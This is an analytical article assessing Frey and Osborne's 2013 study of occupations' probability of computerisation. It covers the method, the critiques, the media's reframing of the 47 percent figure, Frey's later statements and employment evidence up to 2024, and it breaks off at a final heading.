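# How Carl Benedikt Frey's 2013 automation predictions have held up

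## What the 2013 study measured

*The Future of Employment* (2013) estimates how many American jobs computers and robots could take over. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning specialist, released it as a University of Oxford working paper in September 2013, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published a revised version in 2017. They scored 702 US occupations from 0 to 1 on their probability of computerisation and reported that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations scoring above 0.7. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, a critical review from the University of Melbourne, counted more than 4,100 citations of the study by August 2019. By then, other researchers had applied the 2013 scores to countries including Finland, Japan and South Africa.

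Frey and Osborne defined computerisation as the automation of a job by computer-controlled equipment. Economists already identified the jobs computers replace by looking for routine work, meaning work that follows explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had made that test too narrow, because a program that finds patterns in large amounts of data does not need anyone to write the rules down. They expected machines to be able to do some non-routine work, such as truck driving and legal writing, but not persuading people. They therefore set out to measure what still prevented machines from doing a job.

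### From expert opinions to scores

The scores start from human judgement. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers reviewed job descriptions in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and working conditions of occupations. For each occupation, they asked whether its tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought every task could be automated, even if some had to be simplified first, and otherwise a 0.

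Frey and Osborne labelled only the 70 occupations they were most confident about. They gave 37 of these a 1, meaning automatable, including cashiers, taxi drivers and loan officers. Physicians and surgeons, a single occupation in the official classification, received a 0, meaning not automatable. Telemarketers were not labelled, so their score came from their resemblance to the labelled occupations.

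To measure resemblance, Frey and Osborne named three kinds of ability that engineers had trouble reproducing, and called them bottlenecks. They chose nine O*NET variables to represent them:

| Bottleneck | O*NET variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; work in cramped spaces and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts |
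| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

For eight of the nine variables, O*NET rates the level of ability a job demands; for cramped work, it records how often the job requires it. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, packing oranges into crates quickly a medium one, and performing open-heart surgery a high one. In a sketch of the perception and manipulation scale, Frey and Osborne placed surgeons at the high end and telemarketers near the low end. They thought telemarketing does not necessarily take much social intelligence either, even though it involves talking to people all day. The choice of variables was a judgement. Coelli and Borland counted 246 job characteristics in O*NET and found no detailed reason for choosing these nine over others, such as complex problem-solving.

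A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method for sorting cases into two classes, connects the ratings to the labels. Each occupation is a point *x* with nine coordinates. The method supposes a hidden quantity *f*(*x*), a kind of underlying automatability, and converts it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*(*x*)))

When *f* is zero the probability is 0.5, and as *f* grows the probability approaches 1. In ordinary logistic regression, *f* is a weighted sum of the nine ratings. A Gaussian process doesn't fix the shape of *f* in advance and assumes, roughly, that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of *f*. Originality could then matter a lot in one kind of job and hardly at all in another. For an occupation with ratings very different from those of every labelled occupation, the probability moves back towards 0.5.

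Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 labels and predicting the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that an occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than an occupation labelled 0. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The Gaussian process reached 0.894, and the linear model 0.827. These scores measure how well the classifier could reproduce the labellers' opinions from nine ratings of each occupation, not how well it predicted what later happened to the jobs. Frey and Osborne treated the labels as noisy measurements of a truth that nobody could check until an occupation had been computerised.

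They then trained the classifier on all 70 labels and computed a score for every occupation. Telemarketers ranked highest, at 0.99. Physicians and surgeons scored 0.0042, the fifteenth lowest of the 702.

The computed score could also override the experts' label, and for six of the 70 hand-labelled occupations it fell on the other side of 0.5. Waiters and waitresses moved furthest, from a label of 0 to a score of 0.94. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, counted this as a success for the algorithm, citing Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters. One chain shows that such a restaurant can exist, but it is weak evidence that the experts had misjudged waiters' work in general.

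### The cut-off and the 47 percent

Frey and Osborne divided occupations into three bands by score, with cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.7, and added up the 2010 employment in each band. Of about 138 million jobs, 47 percent were in high-risk occupations (those above 0.7), which became the headline number, 19 percent were in the middle band and 33 percent were in the low one. All jobs in an occupation were assigned to the same band, so the 47 percent includes every carpenter (0.72) but no light delivery truck drivers (0.69).

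The total describes technological exposure, meaning the work that machines could do within a period that Frey and Osborne left unspecified. They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. Their calculation leaves out future wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and it takes the 2010 mix of jobs as given.

The total depends heavily on the choice of upper cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated it for a range of cut-offs and replaced the Gaussian process with two logistic models fitted to the same 70 labels. Their employment figures exclude the self-employed, which probably explains why they get 48.2 percent at a cut-off of 0.7 rather than the 2013 study's 47 percent.

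| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's scores | Logistic model | Logistic model with non-linear terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |

*Share of US jobs in occupations above each cut-off, from Coelli and Borland's recalculation.*

Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.7 has no particular basis in engineering or economics. With the same scores, a different cut-off could have led them to report nearly two thirds of jobs as high risk, or less than one third. The order of the occupations doesn't depend on the cut-off, so we can test whether high-scoring occupations fared worse than low-scoring ones without using a cut-off.

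### Weak points in the scores

The ranking of occupations also has problems, starting with the experts' labels. The experts gave accountants and auditors a 1, meaning automatable, and the occupation scored 0.94. Under their own rule, that label required them to consider tasks on its O*NET list such as interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and supervising audits automatable. Coelli and Borland concluded that the experts knew too little about the work. They also objected to the question's phrase about big data because it assumed the information was already available, when collecting it is a large part of many skilled jobs. Part of their argument is dated because it relied on the view, common in 2019, that AI could not interpret information, but their criticism of how the experts reached the labels does not depend on that view.

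The labels also follow the older routine measure closely. Coelli and Borland classify 20 of the 70 hand-labelled occupations as routine. The experts marked 19 of those 20 as automatable, compared with 18 of the 50 non-routine occupations. Scores from a model trained on these labels will partly repeat what economists could already predict from routine work, so any later test has to separate the scores' predictive power from that of the routine measure.

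If dexterity is a bottleneck to automation, occupations that need more of it should have lower automation scores, but they tend to have higher ones. In Frey and Osborne's averages, manual dexterity is 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones, and finger dexterity rises from 36 to 40. Originality and persuasion fall as expected, from 51 to 32 and from 48 to 32. Coelli and Borland found that among the 70 hand-labelled occupations, the perception and manipulation ratings had no clear relation to the label. They think dexterity likely rises with risk across the full list because jobs that demand it tend to demand little creative or social skill. When they used logistic models instead, the pattern weakened but did not reverse.

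A high score therefore mainly means that a job requires little originality or social skill, and is a poor guide to whether a robot could do the physical work. Roofers, for example, score 0.90. Frey and Osborne justified high scores in construction by arguing that prefabrication moves the work into factories, where conditions vary less and robots work better. But dexterity ratings do not capture how builders might reorganise their work.

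The study scored whole occupations, so a score of 0.87 is the estimated probability that machines could do the whole job, not the share of its tasks they could do. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that they captured no variation within occupations. In *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016) tried to recover this detail by spreading each score over the occupation's tasks, with the condition that related tasks should get similar probabilities. Some scores then looked odd. Compensation and benefits managers have a score of 0.96 in the 2013 list, but the probabilities of related tasks in other occupations implied only 9.1 percent. A World Economic Forum article, *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), pointed out that most bookkeeping clerks also deal with people face to face, although their score is 0.98.

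### The estimates of 9 and 14 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage based a rival estimate on this last objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They related the 2013 scores to the tasks that individual workers reported in PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, and estimated that 9 percent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), they reported that the US share fell from 38 to 9 percent once they allowed for different tasks within occupations. An OECD working paper, *Automation, skills use and training*, also used the 2013 expert assessment and PIAAC, and estimated 14 percent. Osborne and Frey replied to both in April 2018. They found it hard to believe that truck drivers' tasks differ enough to bring 47 percent down to 14, and they expected firms to simplify tasks in order to use new machines.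 They also objected that Arntz and colleagues had used sex, education and income as predictors, so that a woman with a doctorate who drove a taxi counted as safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven one for decades. Coelli and Borland criticized the 2013 study but agreed with Frey and Osborne that differences between workers in the same occupation do not seem to explain the gap with the 9 percent figure. They attributed the gap mainly to the coarse PIAAC data, which sort workers into 39 occupational groups and blur the differences inside each group.

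In *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) found that the form of the labels was a further cause. They asked 35 Austrian experts whether digital technology would replace a significant part of the characteristic tasks of 100 common occupations within ten years, a looser question than the one asked in Oxford. When they reduced the answers to yes or no and kept only occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed, the predicted probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, leaving a large high-risk group. Averaging the answers instead moved most predictions towards the middle, and few workers were in occupations with a probability above 0.7. The ranking of the broad occupational groups did not change significantly.

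The 2013 scores also cluster at both ends of the scale. Frey and Osborne had read the gap in the middle as a plateau between two waves of automation, but Coelli and Borland thought the model and the even split of the labels more likely explained it. In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey defended the extreme scores as justified confidence because the classifier had predicted most held-out labels correctly. But the experts had labelled only the occupations they found easiest to judge, so the classifier's accuracy on those is weak evidence that its confidence about the other 632 was justified.

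## What the paper said about timing, and how Frey has described it since

The probabilities of computerisation have no dates attached. Frey and Osborne discuss timing only when they interpret the results. In some places they say they are not making a forecast, but in others they suggest a period of one or two decades and name the workers machines would probably replace first. Frey has since relied mostly on the disclaimers.

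### The passages on timing

The main passages in the September 2013 working paper, in page order, are these:

| Page | Wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | "unlikely to be substituted by computer capital over the next decade or two" | Occupations that depend on the bottlenecks |
| 34 | "at some indeterminate point in the future" | When anyone could check whether an occupation is truly computerisable |
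| 36 | "we make no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition" | The future mix of jobs |
| 38 | "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" | When machines could do the work of high-risk occupations |
| 38 | "a rough timeline" | The scale of probabilities from 0 to 1 |
| 42 | "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated" | The limits of the 47 percent estimate |
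| 44 | "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two" | When machines could take over the jobs at risk |

In one sentence on page 38, Frey and Osborne left the period open with "some unspecified number of years" but also suggested "perhaps a decade or two". They repeated only the first phrase in the limitations section on page 42, and used both within three sentences in the conclusions on page 44.

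The next sentence on page 38 presents the probability scale as a rough timeline, with computers likely to replace high-scoring occupations relatively soon. This is somewhat reasonable, because a low score usually means that a job needs creative or social skill, and engineers would have to automate those skills first. But the classifier used no information about dates. Telemarketers' higher score than carpenters' reflects greater confidence that their job could be automated, and the difference can't be converted into a number of years.

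Frey and Osborne then described two waves of computerisation. In the first, machines would probably replace most workers in transport and logistics, the bulk of office and administrative support workers, and production workers. A slower period would follow, in which automating occupations in the middle band, such as installation and repair, would depend on robots with better perception and dexterity. The second wave would reach management, education, health care, science and the arts, once machines had creative and social intelligence. They placed the first wave in the "near future" but did not date the second. They were more definite elsewhere. On page 4 they expected machines to take over legal writing and truck driving soon, and on page 21 they called forklifts and agricultural vehicles "imminently automatable".

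Several of these statements are about replacement, which is a stronger claim than technological exposure. A machine may be able to do a job for years before employers find it worth buying. Frey and Osborne discussed the reasons for such delays on pages 42 and 43. One was the price of machines relative to wages. Cotton production in the eighteenth century seems to have mechanised at first only in Britain, where wages were relatively high. Another was regulation, as California and Nevada were still changing their laws to allow driverless cars. Frey and Osborne also noted that forecasts of technology have a poor record, citing Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who claimed in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. They nevertheless expected labour to become more expensive relative to equipment in the long run, so they thought costs would affect "the timeline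 of our predictions" more than the eventual outcome.

Frey and Osborne also left new jobs out of the calculation. On page 13 they distinguished a destruction effect, in which technology replaces workers, from a capitalisation effect, in which companies enter productive industries and employment there grows. The study covers only the destruction effect, although the capitalisation effect had historically been larger. Even if machines took over every high-risk job, 47 percent of workers would not necessarily be out of work.

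### How the estimate became a forecast of job losses

The wording shifted within fourteen months. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had written "potentially automatable" and "perhaps a decade or two". They then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to estimate how many British jobs were at risk, using the 2013 method. Deloitte's text, which the Future of Work Hub (2014) carried, put 35 percent of UK jobs at "high risk of disappearing over the next two decades". A year later Deloitte described the same finding as a high risk of automation in the next 10 to 20 years, which is closer to the 2013 wording. In *Agiletown* (2014), its report on the project, Deloitte also expected new jobs in London to outweigh the losses.

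Two news articles removed more of the hedging by counting every high-risk job as a lost job. On 10 November 2014, the London newspaper City A.M. published *10.8m jobs set to be replaced by robots* (Bentley, 2014). The figure covered the whole UK over 20 years, although Bentley's first sentence said only that the jobs "could be replaced". The next day, the trade site Consultancy.uk wrote in *Deloitte: Robots threatening a third of UK workforce* (2014) that Deloitte's report predicted robots would "displace almost 35% of UK jobs" in twenty years.

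People also used the 47 percent figure in arguments about unemployment policy. Williams (2020) reported in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, a New Statesman interview, that Olli Kangas, one of the chief architects of Finland's basic income trial in 2017 and 2018, had cited the study. Others used the study to compare jobs' exposure to automation, which doesn't require estimating when jobs will be lost or how many. The White House Council of Economic Advisers combined the study's scores with wages and found that 83 percent of US jobs paying under $20 an hour faced pressure from automation, against 4 percent of jobs paying over $40.

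### Frey's account from 2018 to 2020

In April 2018 Osborne and Frey wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They added that they had made no claim in it about the pace of automation. They compared their caution with that of Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1960 that routine jobs would decline but gave no timeline. As evidence they quoted the limitations passage on page 42, which does not mention the "decade or two". They were right that the study did not predict how many jobs employers would automate, but the passages on pages 38 and 44 contradict their claim about timing.

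They also compared the 47 percent with the decline of farming, which employed more than 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and less than 2 percent by 2018. They argued that someone assessing the exposure of jobs in 1900 would probably have arrived at a similar figure. The comparison is a fair answer to people who read 47 percent as a forecast that employment would collapse. But it is weak evidence that the estimate was accurate, because the 1900 assessment is imagined. It also fits poorly with the claim that the study was only about exposure, since most of the farm jobs did eventually disappear. If farming is the model, most existing high-risk jobs will disappear too, at an unknown date.

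Elsewhere in the same article they took the waiterless restaurant as proof that their algorithm was right, so they were treating the scores as claims that events could confirm.

Frey's institution, the Oxford Martin School, still called the study "a startling prediction about the future of work" in *Robot-proof* (2019). That July, Frey told Axios (2019) that many technologies in development looked likely to replace workers instead of helping them. The examples were cashierless stores, Google's AI assistant and autonomous vehicles, which threatened cashiers, call-centre staff and drivers. Frey, who had written a history of automation by then, also said that extrapolating from the past should not reassure anyone.

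When Williams asked in September 2020 whether he stood by the research, Frey called it "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The word "prediction" conflicts with the 2018 article less than it seems to, because Frey was defending the study against lower estimates from the OECD and the consultancy McKinsey, and in machine learning a prediction can mean a model's estimate for an unlabelled case. In the same interview he distinguished jobs at high risk of automation from jobs that firms will automate, which depend on businesses' appetite and on social and political conditions. But he did forecast that the pandemic recession would speed up automation.

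### The 2023 reappraisal

Frey and Osborne revisited the study in a September 2023 working paper, *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*. By then, large language models, which produce text in response to written requests, could do things that the 2013 study had counted as difficult. Frey and Osborne partly relaxed each of the study's bottlenecks to automation. *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (Frey, 2023) summarised the changes, and *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (Frey and Osborne) explained the reasons for them.

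| Bottleneck | What they now thought machines could do | What they still thought difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence | Many remote and transactional exchanges | In-person contact and long-standing relationships |
| Creative intelligence | Text in existing styles and new combinations of existing ideas | Original work with no clear goal to optimise |
| Perception and manipulation | Low-stakes work in simplified settings, such as warehouses | Driving and other work where mistakes are costly |

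The largest revision concerned social intelligence. Frey proposed a new rule of thumb that AI can potentially automate any task people can do remotely. None of the nine O*NET variables behind the 2013 scores measures whether work is remote, so a job that involves a lot of persuasion is rated as requiring social skill whether the persuading happens by email or in person.

Those nine variables also leave out how serious mistakes would be. Osborne said that physical work was hard to automate because people cannot accept mistakes in it, and that models whose decisions nobody can explain would make many. For that reason, he and Frey thought generative AI was less likely to take over driving than customer service. Because this applies to only one kind of AI, it does not formally withdraw their 2013 view that machines would soon drive trucks, but it adds a reason for delay that the scores could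 not reflect.

Frey and Osborne did not recalculate the scores. Meyer (2023), in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, reported that they were holding off on a new headline figure because they expected AI to simplify many in-person tasks without taking them over. That could let less skilled people into an occupation and lower wages, as Uber had lowered taxi drivers' wages, without eliminating many jobs. Frey told Meyer that the bottlenecks would not last indefinitely but were still relevant.

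Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that the remaining obstacles would be overcome soon. They argued that language models had already been trained on much of the internet, AI-written text would degrade the remaining data, chips were approaching physical limits, and training used a lot of energy. Models have kept improving quickly since, so this part of the reappraisal has held up worst. The forecast applied only "in the absence of major breakthroughs", and they didn't define a breakthrough, so it is hard to say whether the forecast failed.

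### Statements from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Frey was describing the study mainly as a way of thinking about work. On the Super Data Science Podcast's *AI, Automation and the Future of Work* (2025), he said that he and Osborne had not expected the media storm and had been trying to update economists' framework for dividing work between people and computers. His account matches the introduction to the 2013 paper but leaves out the paper's passages on timing.

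His evidence to British MPs in July 2026 bears more directly on the first wave. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records him saying that AI had so far had little effect on labour markets outside pockets such as translation and coding. He expected some outright automation "further down the line", probably in transport and logistics. In 2013, he and Osborne had expected jobs in these fields to be among the first that machines would take over.

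Frey explained that such automation takes time because firms have to reorganise the work. Factory owners restructured production and then brought in machinery, rather than replacing craftsmen with robots that copied their movements. For the same reason, he doubted studies that count up tasks and conclude that machines can do 75 percent of a job, since a firm may find that it does not need the other 25 percent. This argument supports the 2013 study's approach of scoring whole jobs with some allowance for simplified tasks, but it also means that a list of present-day tasks is a weak guide to when a job will disappear. At the same hearing, Adam Cantwell-Corn of the Trades Union Congress said that driverless cars had already eliminated some jobs where companies had introduced them widely, but that the bigger effect was lower pay for the remaining drivers.

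In November 2026 the Oxford Martin School's *Preparing societies for the future of work* stated that the 47 percent figure in the 2013 study concerned technological capabilities and "did not predict how many jobs would disappear or when". The school had called the same study a prediction in 2019. The new description is accurate about the number of jobs but too strong about timing, since pages 38 and 44 of the study mention a decade or two.

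### What a fair test would be

Frey and Osborne did not forecast a 47 percent fall in US employment, and they left out both new jobs and employers' decisions. People who call the study wrong because most Americans still have jobs are judging it by a forecast that newspapers attributed to it.

Without a time period, the exposure reading gives no way to show that a high score was wrong. Frey and Osborne thought that nobody could check a score until computers had taken over the occupation, which would confirm a high score. Any occupation that machines had not taken over could still be next. The labelling question also assumed that the necessary data would be available, so if machines still cannot do a job, someone can always answer that nobody has collected the right data yet. The suggestion of a decade or two is valuable because it gives critics a point at which to say that a high score was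 wrong.

Two claims can still be tested even if we accept Frey's own description. One is that machines would become able to do the work of high-risk occupations, which researchers can check by comparing what machines can do with what the jobs require. They also need to check low-risk occupations, whose work Frey and Osborne expected machines to remain unable to do over the same period. If machines became able to do low-risk work just as early, the ranking would be wrong even if they could also do all the high-risk work.

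The other claim is about the order in which occupations are affected. If the probability scale is even a rough timeline, high-scoring occupations should show effects before low-scoring ones, and researchers can look for that now. A weak relationship between the scores and employment would not prove that the scores misjudged the technology, because low wages or strict rules may protect a job that machines can do. A strong relationship could have other causes, including offshoring, which Frey and Osborne named as one reason routine jobs had declined. It could also come from the overlap between their scores and the older measure of routine work.

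One decade from September 2013 ended in 2023, and two decades end in about 2033. If machines still cannot do the work of a high-risk occupation, the prediction for that occupation is already late on a one-decade timeline, but has almost seven years left to come true on a two-decade timeline.

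## Whether employment fell in the high-risk occupations

Employment in the high-risk occupations as a group rose in the five years after the study, but more slowly than employment in other occupations. Coelli and Borland made the fullest comparison, setting the 2013 scores against employment figures for 2013 and 2018 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). They covered 701 of the 702 occupations, leaving out hunters and trappers because the BLS does not report employment for them. They weighted each occupation by its 2013 employment, so millions of cashiers counted for far more than a few thousand motorboat operators.

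Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent over the five years, compared with 10.9 percent in all other occupations. This is weak evidence that high-risk occupations did worse, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time even if there were no real difference (p = 0.148).

The cut-off also throws away information, since it treats scores of 0.71 and 0.99 as the same. When Coelli and Borland used the full score instead, the relationship was clearer. Their best-fitting line is:

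predicted growth in percent = 13.01 − 6.59 × score

The line predicts growth of about 7.1 percent for an occupation with a score of 0.9 and about 12.4 percent for one with a score of 0.1. The difference is roughly one percentage point a year, and chance would rarely produce a slope this steep (p = 0.006). But even an occupation with a score of 1 has predicted growth of 6.4 percent, and the score accounts for only 2.4 percent of the variance in growth across occupations (R² = 0.024).

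### Comparison with routine work

Frey and Osborne intended their scores to improve on the older measure of routine work. To test whether they did, Coelli and Borland sorted occupations into four groups: routine cognitive (office and sales jobs), routine manual (production and machine-operating jobs), non-routine cognitive (managers, professionals and technicians) and non-routine manual (cleaning, food, protective and personal service jobs). They also tried a separate index of how routine an occupation's tasks are, which was available for 666 occupations.

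| What the model includes | Coefficient on the 2013 score | p-value of the score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | −6.59 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Score and the four work groups | −2.69 | 0.345 | 0.084 |
| The four work groups alone | – | – | 0.082 |
| Score and the routine-task index | −1.59 | 0.704 | 0.054 |
| The routine-task index alone | – | – | 0.053 |

*Models of US employment growth by occupation, 2013 to 2018, from Coelli and Borland.*

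Adding the score to a model that already includes the four occupational groups barely improves it. Employment grew by only about 1 percent in office and sales jobs, and by 11 or 12 percent in each of the other three groups. In 2013, 81 percent of office and sales workers were in high-risk occupations, compared with 12 percent of managers, professionals and technicians. Much of the scores' success therefore came from separating office and sales jobs from professional ones, which economists could already do.

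Coelli and Borland's conclusion that the scores add nothing to a forecast based on routine work is a little too strong. The −2.69 estimate has a standard error of 2.85, so the data are compatible with anything from a fairly large negative effect to a small positive one. Frey and Osborne also expected the scores to be most useful for non-routine work that machine learning would make it possible to automate, but by 2018 few employers had machines that could do such work.

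The result was similar when they started from 2010, the year of the job descriptions and employment figures that Frey and Osborne used. Employment grew by about 12.0 percent in high-risk occupations between 2010 and 2018, and by 15.5 percent in the rest. The coefficient on the full score was −7.05, but with a larger standard error of 3.87. It became slightly positive, at 1.90, after they allowed for the four work groups.

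Coelli and Borland also tested dexterity, which Frey and Osborne had called a bottleneck to automation even though their high-risk occupations tended to need more of it. They divided employment into thirds by how much perception and manipulation the work requires. Occupations in the lowest third grew 6.3 points less than those in the middle third, which suggests that physical skill protected jobs, although occupations in the top third did not grow more than those in the middle. Adding these thirds to the 2013 score raised R² from 0.024 to 0.058, so Frey and Osborne's idea about dexterity may have been better than their scores' treatment of it.

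### The occupations that writers used as examples

In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) examined 27 occupations that four widely cited works, including the 2013 study, had used to illustrate the threat from robots and AI. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, close to the 7.8 percent that the BLS had projected and slightly above the 6.6 percent growth in all US jobs.

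This is not the 2013 study's high-risk list. It includes lawyers, for example, whose score is 0.035. Adding the 2013 scores to some of Handel's figures shows how loosely they match:

| Occupation | 2013 score | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Loan officers | 0.98 | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | +3.5% | +2.8% |
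| Paralegals and legal assistants | 0.94 | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Freight and stock labourers | 0.85 | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Lawyers | 0.035 | +13.0% | +8.5% |

Telemarketing had one of the highest risk scores and lost half its jobs, which fits the ranking. Computer programming was in the middle band but lost almost as large a share. Neither case is clear evidence about automation, because BLS researchers attributed the fall in telemarketing mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and the decline in programming mostly to offshoring. Changing job titles may also have contributed to the decline in programming, since the number of applications software engineers rose by 83 percent over the same decade.

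Handel separated the ten occupations that only recent robotics and AI were likely to affect from the 17 that older computing had already changed. Employment grew by 13.9 percent in the ten and by 2.7 percent in the 17. He concluded that most of the damage to employment came from established technologies whose effects take decades to work through. The five largest job losses between 1999 and 2018 support his conclusion. They were among data entry keyers (0.99), telemarketers, computer programmers, sewing machine operators (0.89) and word processors and typists (0.81). Four of these five are high-risk occupations, but they had been shrinking long before 2013, so giving them high scores required little foresight.

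Handel read the 47 percent as a forecast that total employment would fall by that much in 20 years, but the 2013 study made no such forecast. His evidence against such a fall is strong, since only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of jobs in 1999, shrank by a quarter or more per decade up to 2018. His figures are less useful for judging whether the study's scores put occupations in the right order.

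In his slides, *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, Handel noted that Frey and Osborne had taken their 2010 job numbers from a BLS projections file but ignored the projections in it. He found that BLS projections predicted eight-year changes in the size of the three risk bands better than the 2013 study did. He expected the high-risk share of employment to fall by only two to four percentage points between 2010 and 2030.

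The BLS projections were less reliable for single occupations. Atalay (2020) pointed out in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* that the BLS projected in 2010 that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 percent over the next decade. The 2013 automation score of 0.99 for telemarketers was a better warning that their employment would fall.

*Oops* (2022), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, picked out two occupations at opposite ends of the 2013 ranking. Employment of insurance underwriters (automation probability 0.99) rose by 16.4 percent between 2013 and the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists (0.0028) fell by 8.9 percent. Both are exceptions to the predicted pattern, but two occupations out of 702 are too few to show whether the ranking worked.

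The article's correlation for the whole list is more useful, but its wording is ambiguous. ITIF reported a "negative correlation" of 0.26 between the risk of job loss and actual job loss, which literally means that riskier occupations lost fewer jobs. But the article's next sentence implies that riskier occupations were slightly more likely to shrink. ITIF probably meant a correlation of −0.26 between the risk score and employment growth. If so, the score accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth, which is more than Coelli and Borland found but still little. ITIF did not say whether it weighted occupations by size.

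### Results from 21 countries

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, found a larger gap. They followed 38 broad occupational groups in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Employment grew by 6 percent on average in the riskier half of the groups and by 18 percent in the safer half.

*Automation, skills use and training* supplied the risk estimates behind the 6 and 18 percent figures. It started from the 2013 experts' judgements but estimated the risk for individual workers' jobs, so the comparison did not use the 2013 scores. The result supports the general idea that the experts' judgements help predict later employment, but it does not validate the scores of the 702 US occupations. Both percentages are unweighted averages, so a small occupational group counts as much as a large one.

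The OECD's 2021 policy brief on the study called the estimates "good predictors of subsequent employment growth", but there were large exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk, with 50.1 percent of their jobs in the high-risk category, yet their employment grew faster than that of every other group except information technology professionals. Six groups shrank, including clerical support workers, printing workers, metalworkers and sales workers. The brief described all six as high risk, although its chart shows sales workers just below average risk.

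Countries with more high-risk jobs did not have slower employment growth. This is compatible with the gap between occupations, because a country can lose jobs in one occupation and add them in another. Workers in riskier occupations also lost some job stability. After adjusting for age, their time with their employer fell by roughly a month over the seven years for every ten-point increase in risk.

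### Employment since 2019

Later US comparisons have to deal with a break in the data. The BLS began moving to a new occupational classification with the data it collected in 2019, merging some occupations and splitting others. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, therefore started in 2019 and compared official employment figures up to 2024. These are the changes for six of the high-risk occupations they covered:

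| Occupation | 2013 score | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Packaging and filling machine operators | 0.98 | −2% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | −47% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.93 | +28% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | +5% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | −8% |

Telemarketing shrank from about 486,000 jobs in 1999 to 164,000 in 2018, and then halved. US employers had more industrial truck and tractor operators, who include forklift drivers, in 2024 than in 2019, although Frey and Osborne had expected machines to take over forklifts soon.

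On average, employment in this sample fell by 3 percent in the high-risk occupations and by 6 percent in the medium-risk ones. It rose by 1.9 percent in the low-risk occupations, according to Broady's slides on the research. Low-risk occupations did best, as the scores would suggest, but medium-risk occupations did worse than high-risk ones, contrary to the scores.

The averages are fragile, however. Broady and colleagues matched only about 70 occupations, which earlier researchers had chosen because Microsoft's AI assistant was especially applicable or inapplicable to the work. The sample leaves out cashiers, retail salespersons and truck drivers. The averages also give every occupation equal weight, including a small one, fashion and other models (0.98), that grew by 131 percent. Without it, the high-risk occupations would show an average fall of about 6 percent, the same as the middle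 band. The period also includes the pandemic, which affected many occupations for reasons unrelated to automation.

Broader studies disagree about whether change has sped up. In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, Handel (2026) compared the 2013 study and the BLS projections with employment data for 2010 to 2023. He found strong support for the BLS projections of gradual change and little evidence of mass displacement. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) argued that the US labour market had recently begun to change faster, possibly because of technology. They found that employment had declined in low- and middle-paid occupations and that retail sales employment had fallen by 25 percent in a decade. Both findings broadly fit the 2013 scores, which tend to be high for low-paid jobs and are 0.92 for retail salespersons. In Handel's earlier figures, the number of retail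 salespersons hardly changed between 2008 and 2018, so a test that stopped in 2018 would have missed any later decline.

Official data are also slow to show recent changes. The economist Gad Levanon noted that the BLS figures for occupations within industries pool three years of surveys, so the set labelled 2023–25 contains little information from 2025. In their revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used more current payroll records and newer measures of exposure to AI. They found no economy-wide displacement but a widening employment gap for young workers in the most exposed occupations.

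### Why exposed occupations can grow

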